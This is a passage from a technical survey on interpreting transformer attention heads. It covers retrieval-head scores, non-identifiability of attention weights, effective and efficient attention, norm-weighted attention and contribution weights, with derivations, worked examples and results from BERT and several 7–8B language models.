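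Gema and colleagues apply the corollary to two methods for saving memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which take up a lot of memory when the text is long. Fu and colleagues give more of this memory to heads with a high score. They wanted a finer measure than the retrieval score, which is zero for most heads. At each step, they take a head's $n$ most-attended tokens, where $n$ is the length of the answer, and add up the weights of those that belong to the correct answer. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CompressKV*, object to methods that treat all heads alike when deciding which tokens to drop. Gema and colleagues class the head score in *CompressKV* as another sum of attention weights.

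The argument also applies to the token-matching score, although the corollary does not include it. The generated token is the same for every head in the model, so two heads with the same attention pattern match it equally often.

The corollary proves that attention-only scores can fail, but it doesn't show how often they do. Two trained heads are unlikely to have exactly the same attention pattern, but heads with similar patterns get similar scores however much their outputs differ. How serious this problem is in practice depends on how much readouts vary between heads in real models.

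Whether Corollary 2 is an objection also depends on what the score is for. Several recent methods choose heads by attention and then use only their attention. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) selects heads by their attention from a question to the relevant text, and uses those heads to retrieve and rank passages. *QRAE* (2026) sums each head's attention from the last token of the question to the answer tokens, averages over 100 examples, and keeps the heads with the highest totals. It uses them to judge which search results are worth keeping. For these purposes a head only has to attend to the right passage, so its output matrix is irrelevant and Corollary 2 is not an objection.

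*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses heads selected in this way as pointers, but then changes what the whole model attends to. The paper tested Qwen3-8B on tracing a path through a list of links. As the list grew, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. At most steps the selected heads still ranked the right link among the top 5 percent of links by attention, but the attention on it dropped sharply. If those heads' readouts stayed the same, their contributions would have shrunk in proportion. The paper did not measure the heads' outputs, so this is only one possible explanation for the fall in accuracy. Raising the attention on the selected tokens in every head improved results on several long-context benchmarks. The extra attention helps directly only in heads with a positive readout for the right answer.

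Memory allocation is a harder case for attention-only scores, because a head that writes nothing useful does not need its stored tokens. Fu and colleagues' method still does well. On six question-answering datasets, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 32.9 with every token stored. With a budget of 128 entries per head, it averaged 32.0 under their score, 30.4 when they allocated space by the token-matching score, and 28.5 under the best method that did not rank heads across the whole model. Their score also uses different test questions from the token-matching score, and these require some reasoning, so the gain may not come from the formula alone. Gema and colleagues propose replacing Fu and colleagues' score with their own output-weighted score at the same memory budget, but have not tested this.

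## When different attention patterns give the same output

When every source position has the same readout, as Proposition 1 requires, a head's attention shares equal its contribution shares. But because the attention weights sum to one, the head's total is then the same for every attention pattern.

If $r_j = r$ at every source position, then

$$\sum_{j \le i} \phi_{ij} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, r = r \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = r$$

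This is a derivation from the definitions. Gema and colleagues do not draw this consequence from their proposition.

For example, suppose $r$ is 2 and the head puts 0.8 of its attention on the span that holds the answer. The span contributes 1.6 to the logit and the rest of the text contributes 0.4. If the head moved all its attention to irrelevant text, that text would contribute 2 and the logit would not change. In a long text, this head's span contrast is close to 1.6, so the head scores well even though attending to the span made no difference to its total contribution to the logit.

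Whether the span contributes 1.6 to the logit depends on how one removes it. Setting its write vectors to zero lowers the logit by 1.6, but blocking attention to it before the softmax leaves the logit unchanged. Replacing only the query also has no direct effect on the logit. The span contrast is zero when a head's contributions $\alpha_{ij} r_j$ are equal at every position, but it is nonzero when the readouts are equal and the head concentrates its attention on the span.

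Real readouts are never exactly equal, but the argument holds approximately when they are close. The head's total is a weighted average of the readouts, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. If all readouts lie between 1.9 and 2.1, each contribution is proportional to its attention weight to within about 5 percent, and changing the attention pattern can move the logit by at most 0.2.

### Adding the same vector to every write vector

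The argument extends from one direction to the whole output. Add a vector $c$ to every write vector of a head. The output becomes

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} (w_j + c) = o_i + c$$

so it moves by $c$ under every attention pattern. If we now compare two patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the difference between their outputs is $\sum_j (\alpha_{ij} - \beta_{ij})\, w_j$ both before and after the shift, because the differences between the weights sum to zero and $c$ drops out. The pattern therefore acts only through the differences between write vectors.

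The value bias that Kobayashi and colleagues include in BERT's write vectors is a shift of this kind. Write vectors can also have a common part in models without a value bias, since the inputs may share a component. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone find an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 between the write vectors of tokens other than the first. For many vectors of equal length, this would make the squared length of their average about a fifth of each vector's squared length.

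The example head from the first section has write vectors $(-0.1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$ and readout direction $(1, 0)$. Adding $(4, 0)$ to each write vector moves the output from $(0.24, 0.6)$ to $(4.24, 0.6)$. The table gives each measure before and after this larger shift.

| Source position | Attention | Norm-weighted attention | Contribution weight | Logit contribution | Effect of a higher score |
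|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 → 2.34 | −0.03 → 0.54 | −0.06 → 2.34 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.60 → 1.34 | 0.86 → 0.30 | 0 → 1.20 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 → 0.70 | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.30 → 0.70 | 0.28 |

None of the three output-weighted measures ranks the positions in the same order as attention before the shift, but all three do afterwards. The contribution weights are then also close to the attention weights. However, the shift doesn't alter the effect of changing the pattern. Spreading the attention evenly raises the logit by 0.73 both before and after the shift.

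The last column shows how fast the logit changes as the head's score for one position increases. Differentiating the softmax gives $\alpha_{ij}(r_j - \bar{r})$, where $\bar{r}$ is the head's total contribution to the logit. Adding the same constant to every $r_j$ doesn't change this difference. Position 2 has a negative value, although it originally contributed nothing, because some of its extra attention comes from position 3.

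As $c$ grows, norm-weighted attention gets closer to being proportional to attention. So if the two measures agree well in some head, one possible reason is that the head writes nearly the same vector from every position, in which case changing its attention pattern would change its output only slightly relative to the output's size.

One way to remove the shift is to subtract the average write vector $\bar{w}$, which is what the head would write if it attended evenly:

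$$o_i = \bar{w} + \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} (w_j - \bar{w})$$

The sum is then what the pattern adds relative to even attention, but other reference points are possible. For a head that attends to the first token by default, subtracting that token's write vector may make more sense.

### When one token writes nothing

The sum-to-one argument has a realistic exception. Suppose the first token is an attention sink that writes nothing, and every other token has the same readout $r$. Then

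$$\sum_{j \le i} \phi_{ij} = r\,(1 - \alpha_{i1})$$

and the amount of attention that does not go to the sink determines the head's effect. With $r = 2$, a head that gives the sink 0.9 of its attention adds 0.2 to the logit, and one that gives it 0.4 adds 1.2. If the sink has a readout $r_1$ of its own, the total is $r + \alpha_{i1}(r_1 - r)$, so the size of the effect depends on the gap between the two readouts.

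How the head divides its attention among the other tokens still makes no difference. The attention mass on an answer span therefore reliably indicates the effect only if attention that leaves the span goes to the sink. If it goes to other content, the logit stays the same.

Cunningham and Cirone provide a version of this formula for heads whose content tokens write different things. They split the output into two parts:

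$$o_i = \alpha_{i1} w_1 + (1 - \alpha_{i1})\, \hat{w}_i$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is the average of the other write vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. For each head, they fitted the length of the second part to $\kappa\,(1 - \alpha_{i1})$, with $\kappa$ a constant. In most layers, the median head has an $R^2$ above 0.8, so the length of $\hat{w}_i$ is roughly constant within a head.

The fit supports a weaker claim than the exact formula, because it only concerns length, while the formula needs a constant readout. A vector of constant length can point towards the answer at one query position and away from it at another. Attention off the sink is then a fair guide to how much the head writes, but not to the head's effect on a particular logit.

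The sink in their model also writes something, and it has a roughly constant negative inner product $\gamma$ with $\hat{w}_i$. The squared length of the output is then approximately

$$\lVert o_i \rVert^2 \approx \alpha_{i1}^2 \lVert w_1 \rVert^2 + 2\alpha_{i1}(1 - \alpha_{i1})\gamma + (1 - \alpha_{i1})^2 \kappa^2$$

which is smallest before the sink has all the attention. Take $\kappa = 1$, a sink write vector of length 0.3 and $\gamma = -0.06$, for instance. The output is shortest when the sink gets about 0.88 of the attention, with a length of 0.27, compared with 0.30 when it gets everything. With these numbers, attention off the sink would still rank most query positions correctly by output length.

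*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on sink tokens in diffusion language models, instead uses the triangle inequality, which needs no constant. If nearly all the attention goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head must write little. A head can also write little when it attends to other tokens, because their write vectors can cancel.

### How many patterns share one output

When all write vectors are equal, every pattern gives the same output. But different patterns can give the same output even if the write vectors all differ. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) works out when this must happen. It calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output on a given text determines them uniquely.

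To see when it does, stack the $N$ write vectors as the rows of a matrix $T$, so that the head's output is $\alpha T$. A second pattern $\beta$ gives the same output if $(\beta - \alpha)\,T = 0$. The vectors that $T$ sends to zero in this way form its left null space, whose dimension is $N$ minus the rank of $T$. All write vectors come from values with $d_h$ entries, so the rank is at most $d_h$. The null space therefore has at least $N - d_h$ dimensions. The new weights must also sum to one, which removes at most one more:

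$$\text{free dimensions} \ge N - d_h - 1$$

For 3,000 tokens and a head dimension of 128, the attention weights can vary in at least 2,871 dimensions without changing the head's output.

The weights must also stay non-negative. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. Infinitely many patterns therefore give exactly the same output whenever the text has more than $d_h + 1$ tokens.

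Suppose a head of dimension one has three source positions that write $v$, $0$ and $-v$. With attention (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the head writes $0.85v$. Every pattern of the form $(0.85 + a,\ 0.15 - 2a,\ a)$ gives the same output, so there is one free dimension, which matches the count. But $a$ can only lie between 0 and 0.075, so all these patterns put between 0.85 and 0.925 on the first position. The head writes nothing if it attends evenly, or if it puts nearly all its attention on the second position and splits the rest equally between the other two.

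The number of free dimensions does not determine how far the weights can move. Brunner and colleagues point out that the weights have less room to move when some are close to zero, and that a pattern with all its weight on one token may have no alternative. Such a pattern has an alternative only if that token's write vector is a weighted average of the others. If the token's readout along some direction is higher than every other token's, its write vector is not such an average, however long the text is.

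The attention weights can vary more if we fix only their total contribution to one logit. This is a single condition, so at least $N - 2$ dimensions remain. In the example head, attention weights of about (0.87, 0.02, 0.11) and (0.03, 0.89, 0.08) both add 0.24 to the logit, as the original (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) does. However, the full outputs of these patterns differ, and later layers could use the difference.

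### Which attention masses the output determines

Even with thousands of free dimensions, the output may fix the one number an analyst cares about. Suppose that along some direction every write vector in a span $S$ has readout $a$, and every write vector outside it has a different readout $b$. The head's total along this direction is

$$a M_i(S) + b\,(1 - M_i(S)) = b + (a - b)\, M_i(S)$$

We can solve this for $M_i(S)$, so every pattern with the same output puts the same attention mass on the span. The converse also holds. If a sum of weights stays the same in all the free directions, its vector of coefficients must be a linear combination of the columns of $T$ and a column of ones, so such a direction exists.

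The sink is one case of this, with $S$ containing only the first token. A literal copying head is another, since under W1 and W2 the direction $u_y$ separates the answer token from all other tokens. The output then nearly determines the weight on the answer token, though the head can still divide the rest of its attention in different ways. An analyst who relies only on that weight does not need the whole pattern to be unique.

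By the same test, an equal readout everywhere is a very bad case, because along a direction where $a = b$, the mass cancels out of the formula and can't be determined from the total.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose splitting the attention weights into a part in the left null space and a part perpendicular to it. They call the perpendicular part effective attention. It gives the same output as the original weights, and it is the same for all patterns that share that output.

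Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, describe how to compute effective attention. A singular value decomposition breaks the matrix of values into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value. The directions over source positions with a singular value of zero span the null space. One projects the attention weights onto each of these directions and subtracts the sum of the projections from the original weights. This takes one decomposition for each head and each text, so it is slower than reading off the attention weights.

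For the example head, effective attention is about (−0.003, 0.30, 0.08). The first position's weight falls from 0.6 to almost zero because its write vector is a small negative multiple of the third position's. Adding the same vector to every write vector does not alter how the attention pattern affects the output, but it can change both the values and the order of effective attention. For example, adding $(4, 0)$ changes effective attention to about (0.18, 0.30, 0.33), which moves the third position ahead of the second.

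Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT, whose heads have dimension 64, on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, effective attention was identical to the original attention, and the correlation between the two fell as the texts grew longer. The original attention peaks on the separator token, which marks the end of a sentence or passage, in BERT's middle layers and on punctuation in its last layers. Both peaks disappeared in effective attention.

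Sun and Marasović tested this more widely, on BERT models fine-tuned for five language tasks. They used an image classifier to sort attention maps by shape. A vertical stripe means that many query positions attend to the same token, usually a delimiter. For paraphrase recognition, the share of maps with only vertical stripes fell from 31.8 to 13.0 percent when they switched to effective attention. The share with block shapes, which they associate with features of the task, rose from 3.4 to 25.5 percent. For sentiment classification, the changes were small, and block shapes became slightly rarer. In the last layer, effective attention gave less weight to punctuation and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns. It also gave less weight to the separator token in all tasks except sentiment classification. The special token that opens every BERT input kept its weight.

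Two problems weaken these results. The classifier was trained on 400 ordinary attention maps, which have no negative entries, so it may misjudge effective attention. The length of the texts is a bigger problem. Brunner and colleagues report an average of 58 tokens for the development set of the same paraphrase data, and at that length effective and ordinary attention should normally be identical. Padding may explain part of the change. If software pads each text to 128 tokens, the matrix of values gets extra rows and a large null space, even though no head attends to the padding. Effective attention would then change for reasons unrelated to the text.

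Sun and Marasović note that Kobayashi and colleagues, using norm-weighted attention, found small contributions from the opening token as well. The difference could arise because effective attention does not take the length of write vectors into account. It removes only the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. A token with a very short write vector affects the output very little, but it keeps its full weight if that vector is not a combination of the others.

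### Which patterns the head could produce

Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the sign may carry information. Later researchers tried to improve on this, either by ruling out some of the alternative patterns or by choosing a different pattern to represent all those that give the same output.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues count patterns the head could never produce. The scores before the softmax are inner products of queries and keys, so the matrix of scores for a whole text has rank at most $d_k$, the size of a key. The head can produce an alternative set of patterns only if some score matrix within that rank limit yields it.

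To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small classifier with 64-dimensional keys on film reviews. They sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, built 1,000 alternative attention matrices that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. All of these required a score matrix of full rank, but the keys limit the rank to 64, so the head could not have produced any of them. However, the alternatives were random, and random matrices nearly always have full rank. The experiment therefore shows that the head cannot produce most alternatives, but it does not show that the head can produce none. Bhardwaj and colleagues only postulate that smaller keys make attention more identifiable.

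With the keys fixed, the pattern at one query position depends only on the query, which has $d_k$ entries, so the head can reach at most a $d_k$-dimensional family of patterns. Most of the 2,871 dimensions therefore lead to patterns that the head cannot produce on that text. The averaged value has $d_h$ entries, and $d_h$ equals $d_k$ in most models, so a small change in the query will typically change the output. The output can still stay the same in special cases, such as when all the write vectors are equal.

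The right count depends on the question. If we ask what the head would have written with a different query, only the patterns it can reach are relevant. But an experimenter can overwrite the attention weights with any pattern, and later layers receive only the output, so the full null space is relevant to questions about such interventions or about later layers.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose an architecture that gives each head 512-dimensional values, one dimension for each token in the longest text, and adds the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. On ten classification datasets, accuracy was mostly similar or better. With 64-dimensional keys, it was 87.7 percent on the film reviews, compared with 80.3 percent for the usual design, although the new design also has more parameters. The trained model's write vectors remained linearly independent up to about 380 tokens, short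 of the theoretical 512. The models had a single layer, and giving values as many dimensions as the text has tokens would take a great deal of computation in a language model that reads thousands of tokens.

### Restoring the probabilities

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, change the projection but keep the architecture. They add a column of ones to $T$ and project the attention weights onto the column space of this larger matrix. They call the result efficient attention. It gives the same output as the original weights and sums to one. Another advantage, which they do not mention, is that adding the same vector to every write vector does not change efficient attention, because this only adds multiples of the column of ones to the other columns.

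Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative. Their proof works for two source positions, but its extension to longer texts fails. In the example with write vectors $v$, $0$ and $-v$ and attention (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), efficient attention is about (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). The weights sum to one and the output is still $0.85v$, but the third weight is negative, so the weights are not a probability distribution.

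If weights must be non-negative, the shortest vector among all valid patterns with the same output is unique. In the example, it is (0.85, 0.15, 0). But nothing in the model makes this vector preferable to the other patterns. The head gave the second and third positions equal attention, while this vector triples the second position's weight and gives the third position none.

Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on text classifiers with a single attention layer between simpler networks, not on transformers. Replacing the original weights with efficient attention barely changed the predictions. This mainly confirms the arithmetic, since the two give the same output by construction. When they instead replaced each weight $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$, the predictions changed much more. This is weak evidence about attention patterns because, with $N$ positions, the new weights sum to $N -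 1$ unless they are rescaled, and a larger output could change the predictions by itself.

### What uniqueness adds to an explanation

Naim and Asher want uniqueness because they think faithful explanations require it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's output. On their account, a faithful explanation requires a claim of the form "if the attention had been different, the prediction would have been different", and that claim is false if another pattern gives the same output.

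Uniqueness would rule out this kind of counterexample at the level of the head, because any other pattern would change what the head writes, but the change could be very small. If the write vectors of two tokens differ only in the fourth decimal place, the output still determines how the head divides its attention between them, but moving half of the attention from one to the other barely changes that output. The change may also have no effect on later layers, so a unique pattern for the head does not imply that the prediction depends on it.

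Even when several attention patterns would give the same output, researchers can read the weights the head used directly from the model. Given those weights, the logit contribution of each token is also well defined. However, the null space rules out the stronger claim that the output required this particular pattern.

A related question is whether one can recover a model's parameters from its behaviour on all inputs. For networks of attention layers, *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) gives conditions that determine which combined query and key matrices can produce a given input–output function. Such results are compatible with those of Brunner and colleagues, because one can learn how a network computes attention from its behaviour over many texts even if its output on one text does not determine the attention weights.

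The example head shows that attention weights can be unique without matching what the head writes. It has three source positions and two output dimensions, and its write vectors do not lie on a line, so only one set of weights that sums to one gives its output. Efficient attention therefore leaves the weights at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). These weights rank the positions in the opposite order to their logit contributions.

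## When attention weights match the size of what is written

Norm-weighted attention, $n_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \lVert w_j \rVert$, is a fixed positive multiple of the attention weights if and only if all the write vectors have the same non-zero length.

Equal length and constant readout are separate conditions. The write vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have equal lengths, but their readouts along $(1, 0)$ are 1 and 0. The write vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ have the same readout along that direction, but the second is about five times as long.

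### What equal length requires of the matrices

The combined matrix $C = W_V W_O$ turns an input into a write vector, so $w_j = \hat{x}_j C$. $C$ is $d \times d$, but its rank is at most $d_h$, the number of entries in a value. In BERT-base, $d$ is 768 and $d_h$ is 64, so each head's $C$ discards at least 704 of the 768 dimensions of its input.

A singular value decomposition of $C$ gives $d_h$ perpendicular input directions $a_m$. Each has a singular value $\sigma_m$, the factor by which the head stretches that part of the input. The stretched parts are still perpendicular to each other, so their squares add up:

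$$\lVert w_j \rVert^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{d_h} \sigma_m^2\, \langle \hat{x}_j, a_m \rangle^2$$

The simplest way to get equal lengths is for all the singular values to be equal and all the inputs to have the same length inside the subspace that the $a_m$ span. Other combinations can also work. For example, with singular values of 2 and 1, inputs whose parts in the subspace are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both give write vectors of length 2. But this balance would have to hold at every source position, and the architecture doesn't enforce it.

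No choice of matrices gives equal non-zero lengths on every text. Without a value bias, an input entirely in the ignored dimensions gives a write vector of zero. With a value bias, that input gives $b_V W_O$. The squared lengths for two opposite inputs $x$ and $-x$ then average $\lVert b_V W_O \rVert^2 + \lVert xC \rVert^2$, so at least one of their write vectors is longer than $b_V W_O$ unless $C$ ignores $x$ too. Equal length therefore depends partly on the text, as a constant readout does.

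### Why normalising the inputs is not enough

RMSNorm may seem to solve the problem, since before its learned gains it gives every input the same length, $\sqrt{d}$. But it fixes the length of the whole input, and the head reads only part of it. Take a residual stream of four dimensions and a head that copies the first two entries and ignores the others:

| Normalised input | Length of input | Part the head reads | Length of write vector |
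|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both singular values of this head are 1, so the differences come only from how much of each input lies in the subspace.

The gains make even the input lengths unequal, because they multiply each entry by a different number. LayerNorm, which BERT uses, also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. Without gains and biases, every input to a BERT head would have a length of about 27.7. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the actual lengths on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The mean was 19.93, with a standard deviation of about 12 percent of the mean in the average layer. In the most variable layer, the lengths ranged from 4.13 to 32.84.

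The write vectors varied in length more than the inputs did, with a standard deviation of 22 percent of the mean in the average head. In randomly chosen heads, the largest singular value was at least 1.8 times the smallest. (This must mean the smallest non-zero one, since a matrix that ignores most of its input has many singular values of zero.) Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the variation comes mainly from the value and output matrices and less from the length of the inputs. That seems right, but the matrices can cause it in two ways, by stretching some directions more than others and by ignoring a larger part of some inputs. We cannot tell from the singular values alone which matters more.

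### How large a lead in attention is enough

Even if the lengths differ, a large enough lead in attention settles the order. Let $k$ be the length of the longest write vector divided by the length of the shortest. For two source positions $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{n_{ia}}{n_{ib}} = \frac{\alpha_{ia}}{\alpha_{ib}} \cdot \frac{\lVert w_a \rVert}{\lVert w_b \rVert} \ge \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{\alpha_{ia}}{\alpha_{ib}}$$

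If $a$ has more than $k$ times the attention of $b$, it also has the higher norm-weighted attention. This bound is the best possible given only $k$, because when $a$ has the shortest write vector and $b$ the longest, a lead by a factor of exactly $k$ gives a tie, and any smaller lead reverses the order. For example, if the write vectors have lengths of 1 and 1.8, attention weights of 0.5 and 0.3 give norm-weighted attention of 0.5 and 0.54.

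In the example head from the first section, the write vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 3, so $k$ is 30. The largest lead in attention is 6, so the bound guarantees nothing about that head.

The same argument works for passages. If a head puts a share $M$ of its attention on a span, the span's share of the total norm-weighted attention lies between two limits:

$$\frac{M}{M + k(1-M)} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{kM}{kM + (1-M)}$$

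We can compute $k$ for two BERT heads from the lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues report. In the head whose write vectors vary most in length relative to the mean, the longest is 12.66 and the shortest is 0.96, so $k$ is about 13. In the head where they vary least, the longest is 6.15 and the shortest is 1.35, so $k$ is still about 4.6. With $k = 4.6$, a span that gets 80 percent of the attention could supply from 47 to 95 percent of the norm-weighted total.

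These are worst cases over the whole dataset, including special tokens, which often have short write vectors. Most pairs of tokens have write vectors much closer in length. In the average head, a write vector one standard deviation above the mean length is about 1.6 times as long as one that is one standard deviation below. If all lengths stayed within that range, a span with 80 percent of the attention would supply between 72 and 86 percent of the total. An attention map is then a reasonable guide to which tokens the head takes a lot from, but small differences between weights don't reliably show which token contributes more.

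The singular values also limit $k$. For a head without a value bias,

$$k \le \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}} \times \frac{\text{longest input part in the subspace}}{\text{shortest input part in the subspace}}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value. Both factors are needed. The head in the table has equal singular values, but one of its write vectors is zero, so $k$ has no upper limit. Conversely, a head can have very unequal singular values and a $k$ close to 1 if the inputs hardly use the directions that it stretches most and least. The ratio of 1.8 in BERT therefore does not mean that $k$ is at least 1.8 on any given text.

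### Why length has to be measured after the output matrix

It would be simpler to use the length of the value $v_j$, which the model already stores, but that length is partly arbitrary. Take any invertible matrix $R$ with $d_h$ rows and columns, replace $W_V$ by $W_V R$, and replace $W_O$ by $R^{-1} W_O$. The product does not change:

$$(W_V R)(R^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O$$

The write vectors, the attention pattern and the head's output stay the same, but each value $v_j$ becomes $v_j R$, which can have a different length.

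Suppose two source positions have values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the output matrix preserves length. With attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8, multiplying attention by value length gives scores of 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the first column of $W_V$ by 10 and dividing the first row of $W_O$ by 10 leaves the model's function unchanged, but the scores become 2 and 0.8, which reverses their order. If the values at a set of positions are linearly independent, a suitable invertible matrix $R$, applied to the values and undone in $W_O$, can give them any nonzero lengths. This also works when heads share values, because every head in the group can undo the same $R$ in its own output matrix.

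The write vector does not have this freedom, because nobody can rescale it without changing what the rest of the model receives.

One can measure lengths after the output matrix without computing the full write vector for every token. The squared length of a write vector is $v_j G v_j^\top$, where $G = W_O W_O^\top$ is only $d_h \times d_h$ and can be computed once per head. If $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, write-vector lengths are proportional to value lengths, so measuring before the output matrix gives the same relative lengths.

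### Early evidence from BERT and translation

Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention weight and write-vector length in BERT have a rank correlation of −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so a high weight on an ordinary word barely helps predict the length of its write vector. For punctuation and special tokens the correlation is clearly negative, down to −0.69 for the separator token, so the heads take less from these tokens than their attention weights suggest.

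The lengths carry information that the weights lack. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and averaged over all heads. The rank correlation with write-vector length was 0.75, so BERT writes longer vectors for rare words. The correlation with attention weight was only 0.06. BERT seems to reduce the contribution of common words through its value and output matrices rather than through its attention weights.

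They also tested norm-weighted attention on word alignment, the task of matching each word of a translation to its source word. They trained five copies of a small German-to-English translation model and, for each English word, picked the German word with the highest score. They counted disagreements with human annotators as errors. When they matched the English word that the model had just read, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8 percent with attention and 25.0 percent with norm-weighted attention. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. The end-of-sentence token accounts for much of the difference between attention and norm-weighted attention, because it received a lot of attention but had a short write vector.

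Kobayashi and colleagues scored a whole layer by adding the weighted write vectors of all its heads and then taking the length of the sum, so the score reflects cancellation between heads as well as the lengths of individual vectors. They judged the scores against human judgement, and a match there does not show that the model relies on the words the score picks. Testing that requires changing the model.

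### Equal length is not enough for contribution weights

Contribution weights also depend on the directions of the write vectors, so equal length is not enough to make them match the attention weights. For example, suppose three write vectors of length 1 are perpendicular to each other and have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The squared length of the output is $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$. Dividing each squared attention weight by 0.46 gives contribution weights of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The order is the same, but the first weight is now 36 times the third instead of six times.

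The ranking of positions can change as well. Suppose the attention weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first write vector is $(0, 1)$, and the other two are both $(1, 0)$. The output is $(0.6, 0.4)$, and the contribution weights are 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35. The position with the most attention has the smallest contribution weight because the other two write in the same direction and reinforce each other.

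The exact condition follows from the definition:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\langle o_i, w_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

The two sets of weights are proportional if and only if the fraction is the same at every source position. Since both sets sum to one, the fraction must then be 1:

$$\langle o_i, w_j \rangle = \lVert o_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{for every } j$$

Every write vector's projection onto the head's output must equal that output. This is the constant readout condition of Proposition 1, with the head's output in place of $u_y$.

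Equal length is not necessary for this either. The write vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$ have lengths of 1.41 and 3.16. With attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the head writes $(1, 0)$. Both vectors have a projection of 1 onto that output, so the contribution weights equal the attention weights.

The condition also depends on the attention pattern, because the pattern determines the output. The write vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ satisfy it when each gets half of the attention. If the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the contribution weights are 0.94 and 0.06.

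An exact match is a very special case. If the condition holds, each write vector is $o_i$ plus something perpendicular to $o_i$. Any other attention pattern over the same positions then also gives $o_i$ plus a perpendicular vector, which cannot be shorter than $o_i$. So the weights match exactly only when the head's output is the shortest vector it could write from those positions. That shortest vector is unique, and in BERT every query position reads from the whole text, so a head could match exactly at every position only if it wrote the same vector everywhere.

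In an appendix, Cunningham and Cirone say that reading attention as contribution implicitly assumes that all write vectors have about the same length and that each has a cosine similarity of about 1 with the output. These assumptions are sufficient but much stronger than the exact condition. If both held exactly, all the write vectors would be identical, and the attention pattern would make no difference to the output. The exact condition only requires the product of length and cosine to be the same for every write vector, so it allows a short vector close to the output's direction and a long one at a wide angle.

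Llama-3.1-8B is far from meeting the stronger assumptions. Cunningham and Cirone report that the cosine similarities between write vectors and the output have a mean of about 0.012. Lengths and cosines vary a lot even among tokens with the same attention weight, especially when that weight is below 0.2.

One can work out an intermediate case by assuming that all write vectors have the same length and that every pair has the same cosine similarity $\rho$:

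$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\rho + (1-\rho)\,\alpha_{ij}}{\rho + (1-\rho) \sum_n \alpha_{in}^2}$$

The contribution weights equal the attention weights when $\rho = 1$ and are proportional to their squares when $\rho = 0$. For values in between, the positions keep the same order, but those with a lot of attention get contribution weights larger than their attention weights, and the others get smaller ones. Cunningham and Cirone found an average similarity of 0.2 between tokens other than the first. At that value, attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become contribution weights of 0.72, 0.23 and 0.05.

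With the first token excluded, the average entropy in Llama-3.1-8B was 2.61 for attention, 2.58 for norm-weighted attention and 2.27 for contribution weights. Attention is therefore spread over roughly 13.6 tokens and contribution over 9.7. Cunningham and Cirone suggest that heads filter tokens by direction, so that well-aligned tokens contribute more than their attention indicates. However, a token with a lot of attention also pulls the output towards its own write vector and so becomes better aligned with it. This arithmetic effect may explain part of the drop in entropy. It is weaker when projecting onto the output of the whole layer, because each token supplies only a small part of that output.

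### What happens when tokens are removed

Cunningham and Cirone compared four token scores in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B: attention, norm-weighted attention, norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight, measured against the layer's output. They averaged each score over the query positions that can read a token. Then they set the write vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text. If a score is good, removing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the lowest-scoring tokens should raise it little.

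On mathematical word problems, contribution weights did best and attention did worst at every removal rate in all four models, with norm-weighted attention in between. Dividing by the length of the layer's output helped slightly, and adding direction gave the largest improvement. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on several question-answering and reasoning tests at higher removal rates when Cunningham and Cirone chose the tokens by contribution weight. Results on ordinary web text were similar, except that DeepSeek-7B departed from the pattern at first when they removed high-scoring tokens. Using one threshold for the whole model instead of one per layer made the results less stable and reduced the advantage of contribution weights.

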